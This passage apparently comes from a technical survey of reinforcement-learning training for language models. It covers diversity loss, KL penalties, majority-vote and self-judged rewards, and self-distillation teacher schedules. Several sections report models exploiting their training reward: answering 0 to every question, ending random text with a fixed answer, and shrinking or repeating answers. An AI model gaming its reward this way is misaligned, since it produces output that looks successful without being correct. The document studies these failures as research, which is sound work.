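Pass@1 rose on every benchmark, including to 75.5 on MATH-500, while pass@256 fell on all of them. GRPO showed the same pattern. On MATH-500, the model trained with GRPO scored higher than the original model with up to four attempts and lower with eight or more. The AIME result is weak evidence because the set has only thirty problems and the fall for REINFORCE is one problem.

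The timing of the loss suggests that it is not necessary for improving accuracy. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and MinervaMath rose only from 37.3 to 37.7, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2 to 70.6.

For a single question with accuracy p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An accuracy of 1% gives a pass@256 of 92%, and 0.1% gives 23%. The benchmark scores therefore fall when already rare correct answers become much rarer. But pass@k depends only on p and k, so a model that produces one distinct solution to a question can score as well as a model that produces twenty. Losing solutions to a training question lowers benchmark pass@k only where it makes the model less able to solve other questions. Chen and colleagues sampled their test answers at a temperature of 0.6, which makes rare answers rarer still, so these scores may understate the ability the models retained.

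A model can also gain new abilities while its pass@256 falls. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. Chance accounts for some of this change, since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

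Their intervention, which restricted training to certain questions, is more informative. When they trained only on questions for which all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder benchmarks. With no correct answers to imitate, these updates only made the sampled wrong answers less likely. Training only on questions with more correct answers could instead lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of correct answers. A method that favours questions with few correct answers matched or exceeded the original model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, but its pass@1 on MATH-500 was 75.6, compared with 77.5 for GRPO.

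Narrowing can also make later training less effective. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths and then AppWorld, and in the opposite order, with three seeds. In both orders, models first trained with GRPO learned the second task less well than models whose training had preserved entropy.

### Penalties towards a frozen reference

A common way to limit drift is to penalise distance from a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The training objective becomes expected reward minus β·KL(π‖π_ref).

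The KL divergence splits in the same way as entropy:

KL(π‖π_ref) = (divergence in accuracy) + ρ·KL(π⁺‖π_ref⁺) + (1 − ρ)·KL(π⁻‖π_ref⁻).

The accuracy term works against the reward because it penalises increases in accuracy. In the example with A, B and C, the ideal update leaves the relative probabilities within the correct answers and within the wrong answers unchanged, but raising accuracy from 0.4 to 0.8 still produces a divergence of 0.33 nats. The last term penalises any change in the relative probabilities of wrong answers, which developers usually have no reason to preserve.

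The exact optimum multiplies the reference probability of each correct answer by e^(1/β) and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. This keeps the correct answers in their original proportions but limits accuracy. With β = 1, a question that starts at an accuracy of 0.4 can reach only 0.64, and one that starts at 0.05 only 0.13. With β = 0.3, the limits are 0.95 and 0.60. The penalty therefore holds back improvement most on hard questions. Petrenko and colleagues note that some developers have dropped the penalty because it limits what a model can learn, and others reset the reference periodically. Each reset makes the drift so far part of the new reference, so slow drift can continue.

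### Conditional KL

Huang and colleagues propose penalising only KL(π⁺‖π_ref⁺), which they call conditional KL. This penalty is zero as long as the correct answers keep their relative proportions, no matter how much accuracy rises. In the example, it is zero after the ideal update to 0.6 and 0.2, and 0.03 nats after the gradient steps that lead to 0.68 and 0.12.

To estimate it, the training software computes how much more likely each correct answer has become since the reference model, as d(i) = log(π(y_i)/π_ref(y_i)). It then subtracts the average over the correct answers in the group:

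ĉ(i) = d(i) − (average of d over the correct answers).

The method subtracts β·ĉ(i) from the reward for each correct answer, which penalises answers that have gained more than the average correct answer and gives a bonus to those that have gained less. It doesn't change the rewards for wrong answers, or any rewards in groups with fewer than two correct answers. A rise in accuracy adds the same amount to d for every correct answer, so subtracting the average removes it.

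Suppose a group contains three As and one B after the gradient steps in the example. A has grown by a factor of 2.27 and B by a factor of 1.2, so d is 0.82 for A and 0.18 for B, with an average of 0.66. With β = 1, each A loses 0.16 of its reward and the B gains 0.48.

If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the expected correction is (n − 1)/G times the exact gradient of the penalty. The correction is therefore weakest on hard questions, where few correct answers appear and sampling noise in π⁺ is greatest. With four answers per question, as in Huang and colleagues' four-epoch experiments, a question the model answers correctly 10% of the time produces two or more correct answers in only 5% of groups.

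They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with GRPO and compared ordinary and conditional KL penalties. A strong ordinary penalty severely limited the gain in reward. Conditional KL allowed a higher reward while preserving the entropy among correct answers. In twenty-epoch runs, conditional KL with β = 1 preserved the distribution of correct answers about as well as ordinary KL with β = 0.3 and was consistently more accurate.

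After twenty epochs, the model trained without a penalty did best on problems similar to its training data, such as those in MATH500, but its pass@k collapsed on Apex2025, a set of much harder competition problems. Conditional KL outperformed an ordinary penalty of similar strength on both sets and on a third, Apex Shortlist. A model with 1.7 billion parameters can solve few problems this hard, so a handful of successes could noticeably change the Apex results.

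The evidence comes from one small model trained on one dataset, apparently with a single seed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that conditional KL still reduces reward somewhat, because the model produces all answers with the same weights, so a correction to one correct answer affects the others.

The method preserves the reference model's preferences among correct answers, including any that were already too narrow. Lochab and colleagues instead aim to make all correct answers equally likely, and give more weight to those to which the model assigns low probability. Compared with GRPO, this raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Average pass@1 changed by at most 0.2 points in the two larger models and fell by two points in the smallest. Fully achieving this goal would make a rambling correct solution as likely as a clear one. In practice,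 their method can only reweight correct answers that the model samples, so it cannot restore solutions that are never sampled.

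## Labels from the model's own votes and judgements

When there is no answer key for rewarding correct answers, the labels can come from a vote among the model's own answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe the procedure. In each round, the model writes m answers to every question in a batch. The training software takes the most common final answer as the label, gives a reward of 1 to answers that match it and 0 to the rest, and makes one reinforcement learning update. The next round starts from the updated model. If 32 answers to a question include fourteen 12s, ten 15s and eight others, the label is 12, and the update reinforces all fourteen solutions that end in 12, whether or not 12 is right.

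Training a model on its own votes often works well. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared published results and found that such training recovered between 55% and 111% of the improvement from training with an answer key. The figures above 100% come from TTRL, which trained on the test questions while its comparison model did not. But the same method has ruined some models, and whether it helps or ruins a model depends on which of the vote's errors accumulate.

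### Two kinds of error in a vote

Wang and colleagues distinguish two errors in a vote. The model's most likely answer can be wrong, which they call population-majority bias, or the most common answer in the sample can differ from the model's most likely one, which they call finite-rollout variation. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability ρ, the chance of finite-rollout variation in a sample of m answers is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²). In this case, a label can differ in correctness from the model's most likely answer only through finite-rollout variation, which makes the label wrong if that answer is right and right if it is wrong.

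| Chance that one answer is right | Answers m | Bound on finite-rollout variation | Exact value | Chance that the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 33 | 7.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.7 | 65 | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 0.3 | 33 | 7.1% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 0.3 | 65 | 0.6% | 0.04% | 99.96% |

The gap is 0.2 in every row, so the sampling error depends only on m. When Wang and colleagues compared votes of 16, 32 and 64 answers on a set of competition problems, votes with more answers made both the labels and the training steadier.

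With more than two possible answers, a vote can pick the correct one even when the model's accuracy is only 0.3. If the correct answer has probability 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each, the correct one usually wins. The vote fails when many samples make the same mistake, which is more likely for a common misconception than for a slip in arithmetic.

### From a small lead to certainty

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse what happens when the answer that wins the vote becomes the next target. In their idealised version, each round of training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. This is the penalised objective from the last section, except that the reference is now the current model, so the gains compound. With β = 1, an answer that starts with probability 0.4 and keeps winning rises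 to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93, while a correct answer that starts at 0.35 falls to 0.04 over the same three rounds. Real training takes one gradient step per round, so the probabilities change more slowly. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that a majority-vote reward drives the model's most common answer towards probability 1 even if it is wrong.

Sampling noise and systematic error are separate within a round, but this feedback can turn the first into the second over several rounds. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability 0.52 and a single wrong answer with probability 0.48. A vote of 33 answers picks the wrong one about 41% of the time. A few such votes early on can push the probability of the right answer below one half, and from then on a larger sample makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

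*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed this process in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the MATH-500 problems. On problems that the model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of votes at the start of training and almost none by the final third. Some decline is inevitable because the researchers selected these problems by their outcome, so the more informative finding is that problems rarely recovered once a wrong consensus had formed.

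In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the thirty competition problems of AIME 2025. The labels were almost all wrong throughout, yet the model's answers came to agree almost completely, and its accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. On 1,351 maths questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, ordinary majority-vote training lowered the same model's accuracy much further, from 39.5% to 10.9%. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on AIME 2025, from 6.1% to 17.4%.

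### Why many wrong labels can give the right update

Training on majority votes can correct some wrong majorities, as well as make the model more certain of its favourite answers. Wilson and colleagues point out that TTRL raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2% in one model. They attribute this to all questions sharing the same weights. In the Qwen3 models they tested, with 64 to 128 questions per batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in its output. A wrong label therefore has little effect by itself, and the effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors from many questions push in the same direction.

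They measured this with the cosine between updates, which is 1 if two updates point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. They stored a compressed gradient for every sampled answer, so they could calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same answers. They split the questions in half and compared the vote's update on one half with the answer key's update on the other.

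That cosine cannot be expected to reach 1, because even two answer-key updates differ when they come from different questions. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine was 0.842 between two answer-key updates, 0.831 between two vote updates and 0.834 between one of each. Dividing the last number by the square root of the product of the first two corrects for the choice of questions:

0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831) ≈ 0.997.

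The corrected cosine was between 0.997 and 1.013 in all five Qwen and Llama models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Sampling error can push an estimate above 1. In the least certain case, the 95% interval extended down to 0.92, so a modest difference in direction remains possible.

Wilson and colleagues split the vote's update into a part along the answer-key update and a sideways part, which they call misdirection. If the errors and the correct gradients have similar lengths, the squared size of the sideways part, relative to the answer-key update, is

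ε·[1 + (εB − 1)·ρₑ]/[1 + (B − 1)·ρ_g],

where B is the number of questions in the batch, ε is the share with a wrong majority, and ρₑ and ρ_g are the average alignments between questions of the errors and of the correct gradients. The table takes ε = 0.3 and ρ_g = 0.022, the alignment they measured in Qwen3-4B-Base on questions with a correct majority.

| Questions per batch | Relative sideways part, unrelated errors (ρₑ = 0) | Relative sideways part, shared errors (ρₑ = 0.022) |
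|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Across a batch, the correct gradients add up while unrelated errors partly cancel. Shared errors also add up, so their relative size levels off at 0.30 however large the batch is. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the measured alignment of the vote's errors was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. The batch update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of the 76 training questions where the majority vote was wrong.

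### Random flips and flips by a rule

Wilson and colleagues corrupted correct labels to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their structure. They flipped the same share of labels either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table gives the corrected cosine with the answer-key update in Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

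| Share of labels flipped | Random flips | Flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping labels at random at a rate ε multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε, so at 30% the expected update is 40% as large and points in the same direction. Flips that depend on answer length train the model to write short answers, and at 30% this effect is stronger than that of the correct labels.

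Aligned errors do little harm if they are weak compared with the correct signal. A frozen reward model, trained separately to predict which answers people prefer, had errors about as aligned as those of the length rule, but its corrected cosine was 0.98. That is slightly below the result for the vote, so a judge from outside the loop does not necessarily give a better direction than the model's own majority.

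### Where the answer key still wins

The two methods did not produce equally good models, even though their directions matched at each step. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions, one with votes and one with the answer key. After twenty steps, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with the answer key. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes, and to 84.5% after training on the answer key. Training on votes therefore mainly taught the model to give its existing majority answer more reliably, while training on the answer key also corrected many wrong majority answers.

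Vote training did correct some wrong majorities. Of the 134 hardest test problems, 66 had a wrong majority at the start, and 13 of those (20%) had a correct one after twenty steps. Drawing a new sample from the same model corrected 7%. The training set did not contain these problems, apart from a few near-duplicates, so the corrections must have come from learning on other questions.

The cause of the remaining gap is unclear. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close it, so noise within a batch is an unlikely explanation. The vote's errors at different steps shared a small common direction, and their sum grew slightly faster than a random walk. In the one-number model, that corresponds to a small b, whose effect eventually outgrows the noise. But these measurements cover only nine steps.

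### How the two accounts fit together

Wang and colleagues' theory is about whether a single label is correct, while Wilson and colleagues' is about the direction of an update computed from many labels. A majority answer can be wrong in a way that more sampling can't correct, and still do no harm to the update from the whole batch. The experiments also differ in ways that make errors more likely to cancel out in one and accumulate in the other.

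Accuracy is one difference between Wilson and colleagues' experiment and the AIME run. Wilson and colleagues had to leave out questions whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because the answer key gives no gradient there. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this left 164 of 256 questions. The vote can still train on the excluded questions, and including them raised the sideways part of its update from 0.43 to 0.75 of the answer-key update's length, although the corrected cosine stayed at 0.985. In the AIME run, accuracy was 0.8%, so at most 23% of questions would have even one correct answer among 32, which left very little correct signal to offset the vote's errors.

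The other difference is how often the questions were repeated. Wilson and colleagues' model saw each question at most once, while the AIME run was set to go through the same thirty questions 240 times. An error specific to one question can cancel against errors on other questions, but it accumulates when the question returns with the same wrong label. Wilson and colleagues say their result should fail in this situation.

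An experiment by He and colleagues tests this explanation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 questions chosen because nearly all of the initial majorities were wrong. After 100 steps none of the labels were correct, yet accuracy rose on two other sets of competition problems. So training on repeated wrong labels can still teach a model something that helps on other questions, such as how to lay out a solution. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, tested their model on the same questions it had trained on, where learning a wrong answer directly lowers accuracy.

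### One answer for every question

The most damaging errors affect all questions at once. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. Performance rose at first and collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer to every question. All of the sampled answers agreed, so each received the full reward. The model still correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar and derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel, but answered 0 both times. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports another case of correct reasoning followed by 0.

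Shafayat and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After collapse, the model produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. They note that this maximizes the reward, because identical answers always agree. Repeating one answer may also be easier to learn than solving the problems.

Wilson and colleagues' theory suggests how this could begin. On hard questions the model's answers are scattered, so a default answer such as 0 can win with only a few votes. Each win trains the model to end with 0, and because this effect is the same for every question, it doesn't cancel out. The answer then becomes more common on other questions and wins more votes, which corresponds to a feedback factor above 1 in the one-number model. This is an inference, because Wilson and colleagues did not analyse the later part of their vote-trained run, where entropy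 rose sharply.

Another experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that feedback between the model and its labels is a larger problem than the initial number of wrong labels. They replaced a share of the correct answers in a fixed answer key with the model's own most common wrong answer among 96 samples. These are the same errors that majority voting would produce, but they stay fixed as the model changes. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with 70% of the labels wrong. With majority votes, which update along with the model, only the maths-specialised Qwen model kept improving. Llama models deteriorated even with fixed errors once half of the labels were wrong.

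### When gains turn into collapse

Collapse here means a loss of accuracy. Its timing varies widely, and step counts from different studies are only roughly comparable because batch sizes differ.

| Study | Model | Training questions | Result with majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,398 | Peak after 400–600 steps, then collapse |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most stable settings | About 17,000 | Collapse after about 1,000 steps |
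| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 512 or more | Collapse within 600 steps |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32 or 128 | No collapse in 600 steps |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | About 17,000 | Collapse by step 40 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, science | 1,024 | Collapse after about 500 steps |

Until the peak, training on the vote can be nearly as good as training on an answer key. Shafayat and colleagues' model roughly doubled its accuracy on held-out competition problems and reached 75% of the final performance of a model trained with the key. Its collapse coincided with a sudden jump in both the reward from the vote and the KL divergence from the original model. A developer without labels could watch for these jumps, though they appear only when the damage is starting.

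Training on small question sets is surprisingly stable, since repetition should make errors accumulate. Shafayat et al. suggest that the model soon gives the same answer every time it sees a given question in a small set. All its answers to that question then get the same reward, so subtracting the average reward leaves no gradient. With a large set, new questions keep producing differing answers, so training continues to push the model towards a single answer for all questions. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 nats with 32 questions and about twice that with 512. The two explanations are compatible, and neither study tested them separately.

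The choice of starting model matters at least as much as the training settings. In He and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, while a model of the same size that had first been fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning did not collapse. They also found that models that last longer under majority-vote training tend to gain more from later training with an answer key. They propose choosing a starting model by the step at which the reward's accuracy falls below 1%. They describe this method as quick and label-free, but as defined it needs labels, because the accuracy is measured against the correct answers.

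Rewards based on confidence alone usually fail faster than voting, and in more varied ways. He et al. tried rewarding the total probability of an answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. At 0.99 per token, a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.37 and a 200-token answer has 0.13, so the model learns to write very short answers. Rewarding low average entropy per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. A third reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's token predictions are from a uniform distribution. It degraded about as slowly as voting in He et al.'s tests but collapsed in every setting that Rahman et al. tried.

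### Keeping the vote from running away

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies on the set of 17,398 problems. Stopping training early, using a labelled 1% of the data (about 174 problems) to decide when, kept performance on other test sets close to its peak. Training on only the easiest third of the problems avoided collapse for three passes through the data. This also worked when they chose the problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed with each other, which requires no labels.

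Their third remedy was to collect all the votes from the original model before training and keep them fixed. Training became stable, and the model performed about as well as with fresh votes. Wilson and colleagues found, however, that after twenty steps labels from the original model delivered only 63% of the answer-key component of the update, compared with 98% for current votes, even though the two sets were almost equally accurate. The studies used different models and measured different things, but both results can be true. Fixed labels weaken each update and also prevent an error from changing the next label.

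*Co-rewarding* collects votes on both the original version of each question and a reworded one. This makes mistakes caused by a particular wording less likely to win the vote, although rewording does not remove misconceptions about the subject. The method outperformed several kinds of majority voting in its original experiments, but in Wang and colleagues' comparison it beat ordinary voting in only two of thirty combinations of model and benchmark.

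Training before reinforcement learning can also help. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. The model could then improve with majority-vote rewards, whereas the standard instruction-tuned version could not. The benefit disappeared when they used the same problems but removed the reasoning from the training answers. This remedy still adds a great deal of outside information, but does so before reinforcement learning starts.

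### Models that grade their own answers

A vote requires final answers that software can compare, which rules out essays and most advice. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding Llama 2 70B offered an alternative, with the same model writing several answers and grading them. The grades supply preference pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Training then usually uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

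−log σ(τ·g),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), τ sets the strength of the preference, and g is the rise in the winner's log-probability since a reference model minus the rise in the loser's. In iterative versions, the updated model writes and grades the next set of answers.

A judge, like a vote, is subject to both sampling noise and systematic error. Repeating the judgement reduces only the noise. If the judge prefers the better of two answers 70% of the time, the majority of nine independent judgements is right 90% of the time, but if it prefers the better answer only 30% of the time, the majority is right 10% of the time.

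When the same model writes and judges answers, it is likely to have the same misconceptions in both roles. If its weights make a false statement probable, the model is likely both to write the statement and to judge it plausible. Training strengthens this link, because an update that makes the model favour long or confident answers when writing also changes the weights it uses to judge. The judge can improve along with the writer, but any error that training introduces can also affect its judgements.

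Wilson and colleagues' tests of self-certainty give some indirect evidence, because self-certainty, like a written judgement, scores an answer with the weights that produced it. The corrected cosine between the self-certainty update and the answer-key update was 0.90 in Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.54 in Qwen2.5-7B. After they removed the effect of answer length, the cosine was between 0.94 and 0.97 in the Qwen models but below 0.8 in both Llama models. A reward of this kind favours confident answers to every question. This error is shared across questions, so larger batches cannot remove it.

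### Noisier preferences as answers become alike

Preference labels also become more sensitive to the judge's noise as the model's answers grow more similar, because the differences the judge has to detect are smaller. Votes don't have this problem, since they become more decisive as the answers converge and their sampling error shrinks.

Suppose the model writes four answers whose true qualities follow a normal distribution, and the judge adds independent noise to each grade. The software pairs the highest-graded answer with the lowest-graded one. The table shows how often the higher-graded answer is the worse of the two, and how much of the gap in grades, on average, reflects a real difference in quality.

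| Spread of true quality, as a multiple of the judge's noise | Pairs in the wrong order | Share of the grade gap that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 80% |
| 1 | 11% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 36% | 6% |

Standard DPO treats every pair as equally reliable, so it gives a pair from the last row as much weight as one from the first. If the two answers are identical, the pair has no effect, because the gradients of the winner and the loser cancel. If they are equally good but worded differently, the judge chooses at random. The expected update is then zero, but the noise still moves the weights. This is neutral drift again, caused by the judge rather than by the sampling of answers. Any consistent preference of the judge, such as one for length, also matters more once the answers no longer differ in quality.

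### Remedies for noisy and biased judges

One remedy is to choose tasks in which checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tried this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking a combination takes only arithmetic, without the search needed to find one. They trained Qwen3 models on 4,000 puzzles, with each model grading its own solutions when prompted to act as a verifier. Around step 200, the grades became less accurate because the model found incorrect solutions that its own checks accepted. The grades then became more accurate again, while the share of solutions that were actually correct kept rising. The models did better than when they were rewarded for confidence.

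The result depended on the judge's ability to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters started above 60% accuracy and passed 80% with either of two grading prompts, while the base model of the same size succeeded with only one of them. Arithmetic is a favourable case because a model can check a sum without relying on the guess that produced it, and there is no comparable way to check an essay.

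Wang and colleagues address the noise in a method for preference training on reasoning problems. They pair answers that match the chosen label with answers that do not, and reduce the influence of questions on which the model's answers disagree. For each question, a pair's weight is proportional to ν^(1/β), where ν is the probability the current model gives to the pair being in the right order, and β is twice the share of answers that agree with the label. When agreement is low, the weight is concentrated on pairs that the model already ranks as the label requires, and these produce smaller updates.

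The adjustment is mild. For two pairs with ν at 0.6 and 0.4, the weights are 55% and 45% when all the answers agree, and 69% and 31% when a quarter of them agree. This lowers the limit on the size of the update by only about 6%. Even so, replacing the adjustable β with a constant reduced accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on 83 competition problems and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500. The method does not correct a confident wrong majority, and its adjustment is weakest in that case.

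Wang and colleagues also changed how they choose the label. Instead of counting answers, they add up how much the last update raised the log-probability of each solution. This form of self-grading raised accuracy on the same two benchmarks by 1.2 and 1.9 points compared with counting. But it also favours answers that training has already reinforced, which could strengthen the feedback over a longer run.

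Finally, they store the model's answers to a question the first time those answers all agree. If a later vote on that question gives a different answer, training returns to the stored answers. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%. The stored answers come from an earlier version of the same model, so they slow the drift but add no information about which answers are right. If the answers first agreed on a wrong result, the method preserves that too.

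With all of these changes, the method matched or beat the best of three other label-free methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. In two of those 24, both on AIME 2025 with models that started below 1% accuracy, every method collapsed. On the MMLU-Pro questions where ordinary voting had cut accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%, the method reached 45.3%.

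## Teachers made from the student's own weights

A vote or a grade gives one label to a whole answer, while a teacher model can supply a target for every token. Developers who have no stronger model can use a copy of the student as the teacher. They then have to decide how old the copy should be and what extra information, if any, to put in its prompt.

Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe the usual procedure, on-policy self-distillation. The student answers a problem. The teacher's prompt contains the same problem plus a reference solution or feedback, such as an error message from running the student's code. At each position in the student's answer, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training updates only the student's weights, to lower the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's. The gradient for each token's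 logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, so the logit rises when the teacher's probability is higher.

As in on-policy distillation from a separate teacher, the gradient is zero when the teacher's and student's predictions match. So if the teacher has the student's current weights, the student learns only what the teacher's extra information adds. A teacher with older weights also moves the student back towards its earlier behaviour.

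With θ for the student's weights and φ for the teacher's, the update rules are:

| Teacher | Weights after step t |
|---|---|
| Current weights plus extra information | φ(t) = θ(t) |
| Snapshot | φ(t) = θ(t) if t is a multiple of M, otherwise φ(t−1) |
| Running average | φ(t) = a·φ(t−1) + (1−a)·θ(t) |

The share a that the teacher keeps is 1 − α in the notation from the start of the report. At a = 1 the teacher is frozen. Snapshots, averages and frozen teachers can also receive extra information, and in recent language-model work they usually do.

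### What averaging does to noise

Suppose a single number describes each model. In every round the student lands on the teacher's value, plus a gain g from the extra information, plus noise ε with standard deviation s. Putting this into the averaging rule gives

φ(t) = φ(t−1) + (1−a)·(g + ε(t)).

If g is zero, the teacher follows a random walk whose steps are 1 − a times the noise, and its variance after t rounds is t·(1−a)²·s². At a = 0.99, the variance takes 10,000 rounds to reach s², the variance of one unaveraged step. So averaging slows the drift without removing it. It also slows learning, because the teacher needs 100 rounds to gain g.

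| Share kept, a | Rounds to gain g | Noise variance by then | Rounds until noise variance reaches s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | s² | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1·s² | 100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01·s² | 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.001·s² | 1,000,000 |

For the same amount of learning, averaging at a = 0.99 cuts the noise variance by a factor of 100, but it doesn't reduce systematic error. If every target is off by b, each round adds (1−a)·b to the teacher's error, which adds up to b by the time the teacher has gained g.

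The factor of 10,000 also assumes that the student reaches the teacher in every round. If the student moves only a fraction k of the way to the teacher, each unit of noise eventually moves both models by (1−a)/(1 − a(1−k)). At a = 0.99 and k = 0.01 this is about one half, because the teacher and student move towards each other at the same rate. Averaging then slows the growth of the variance only by a factor of about four. Fine-tuning with small steps is probably closer to this case.

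### Short tests flatter an averaged teacher

*LoopRPT* (2026), a training method for language models that reuse their layers, includes a proof that an averaged teacher's movement in one step is proportional to 1 − a, where a is the fraction of its old weights the teacher keeps. Over n steps, these movements reduce the original weights' share of the teacher to aⁿ. At a = 0.999, that share is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000, so a short experiment tests a teacher that still consists partly of the original weights.

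*Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an averaged teacher with a = 0.995 and gave it the model's own answers to related questions instead of an answer key. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 3.2 points in four language models after 250 steps, when the original weights still made up 29% of the teacher.

In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) ran much longer tests on image classifiers. The classifiers had learned from clean photographs and had to adapt to corrupted ones without labels. To adapt, the student learned to make its predictions agree with the teacher's on altered versions of each image. On the standard test sequence, the student's accuracy was 27.3% with an averaged teacher (a = 0.999) and 28.8% with a frozen one. When they repeated the sequence twenty times, accuracy fell to 7.9% with the averaged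 teacher and rose to 31.3% with the frozen one. The original classifier scored 18.0% without adaptation.

A frozen teacher can also do worse than an averaged one. In CoTTA, a full adaptation method with other safeguards, the averaged teacher gave 52.8% over twenty repeats and the frozen teacher 35.4%. Over a hundred repeats, however, even a slower average (a = 0.9999) ended well below the frozen teacher. Sójka and colleagues attribute the decline to gradient noise from wrong labels, which enters the teacher and produces more wrong labels. Some of this error must be systematic, since a classifier that confuses two kinds of object will tend to keep confusing them.

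### Snapshots against averages in language models

*When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared schedules for updating the teacher, using Qwen3-8B and multiple-choice chemistry questions. If any of the student's four answers to a question was correct, the teacher's prompt included a correct one.

| Teacher | Accuracy, 100-step run | Accuracy, 300-step run |
|---|---|---|
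| Current weights | Stopped early, answers grew without limit | – |
| Snapshot every 2 steps | 22.5% | – |
| Snapshot every 50 steps | 75.5% | 0% |
| Running average, a = 0.96 | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Frozen | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Snapshot refreshed only after progress | – | 80.6% |

Copying the student's weights into the teacher every 50 steps gave the best results over 100 steps but the worst over 300. The copy at step 150 was made when the student's entropy was unusually high. Accuracy reached zero at step 189, and later copies reproduced the damaged student. Training with this schedule collapsed for all three random seeds in both chemistry and biology, but not in physics. Using an average of the student's weights as the teacher avoided a sudden failure, but the student's entropy still rose from about 0.7 to 3.0.

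The last row is Guo and colleagues' own method. It refreshes the snapshot only if enough steps have passed, the reward has risen since the last refresh, and the longest answers are not too long compared with the average. It refreshed the snapshot three times, the last at step 130. The reward comes from an answer key, so refreshing the teacher depends on information from outside the model. Without the reward condition, the run collapsed at step 218.

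Guo and colleagues conclude that periods of complete freezing matter more than the teacher's age, since the average with a = 0.96 is about as old as the 50-step snapshot. The 100-step comparison is weak support for this, because the snapshot changed only once before the end of that run and the test had 210 questions.

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer match. They trained a language model on maths with SDPO, a form of on-policy self-distillation that uses feedback as the extra information. One teacher's weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's at every step. Another's moved 40% of the way every ten steps and stayed frozen in between, so it moved about as far over ten steps. The average score on five benchmarks was 65.3 with the first teacher and 71.8 with the second, compared with 67.4 before training. On AIME the scores were 34.4 and 55.0. Robert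 and Qader warn that AIME scores can differ by fifteen points between random seeds, but this gap is 20.6 points.

The simple model does not predict that gap. If the student moves 1% of the way to the teacher per step, the two schedules produce almost the same drift, and if it matches the teacher after every step, the ten-step schedule is noisier. So the gap probably comes from amplification (a feedback factor above 1) rather than from independent errors adding up. A frozen interval would interrupt this by keeping a fluctuation in the student out of the next few targets.

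### When a frozen teacher is better

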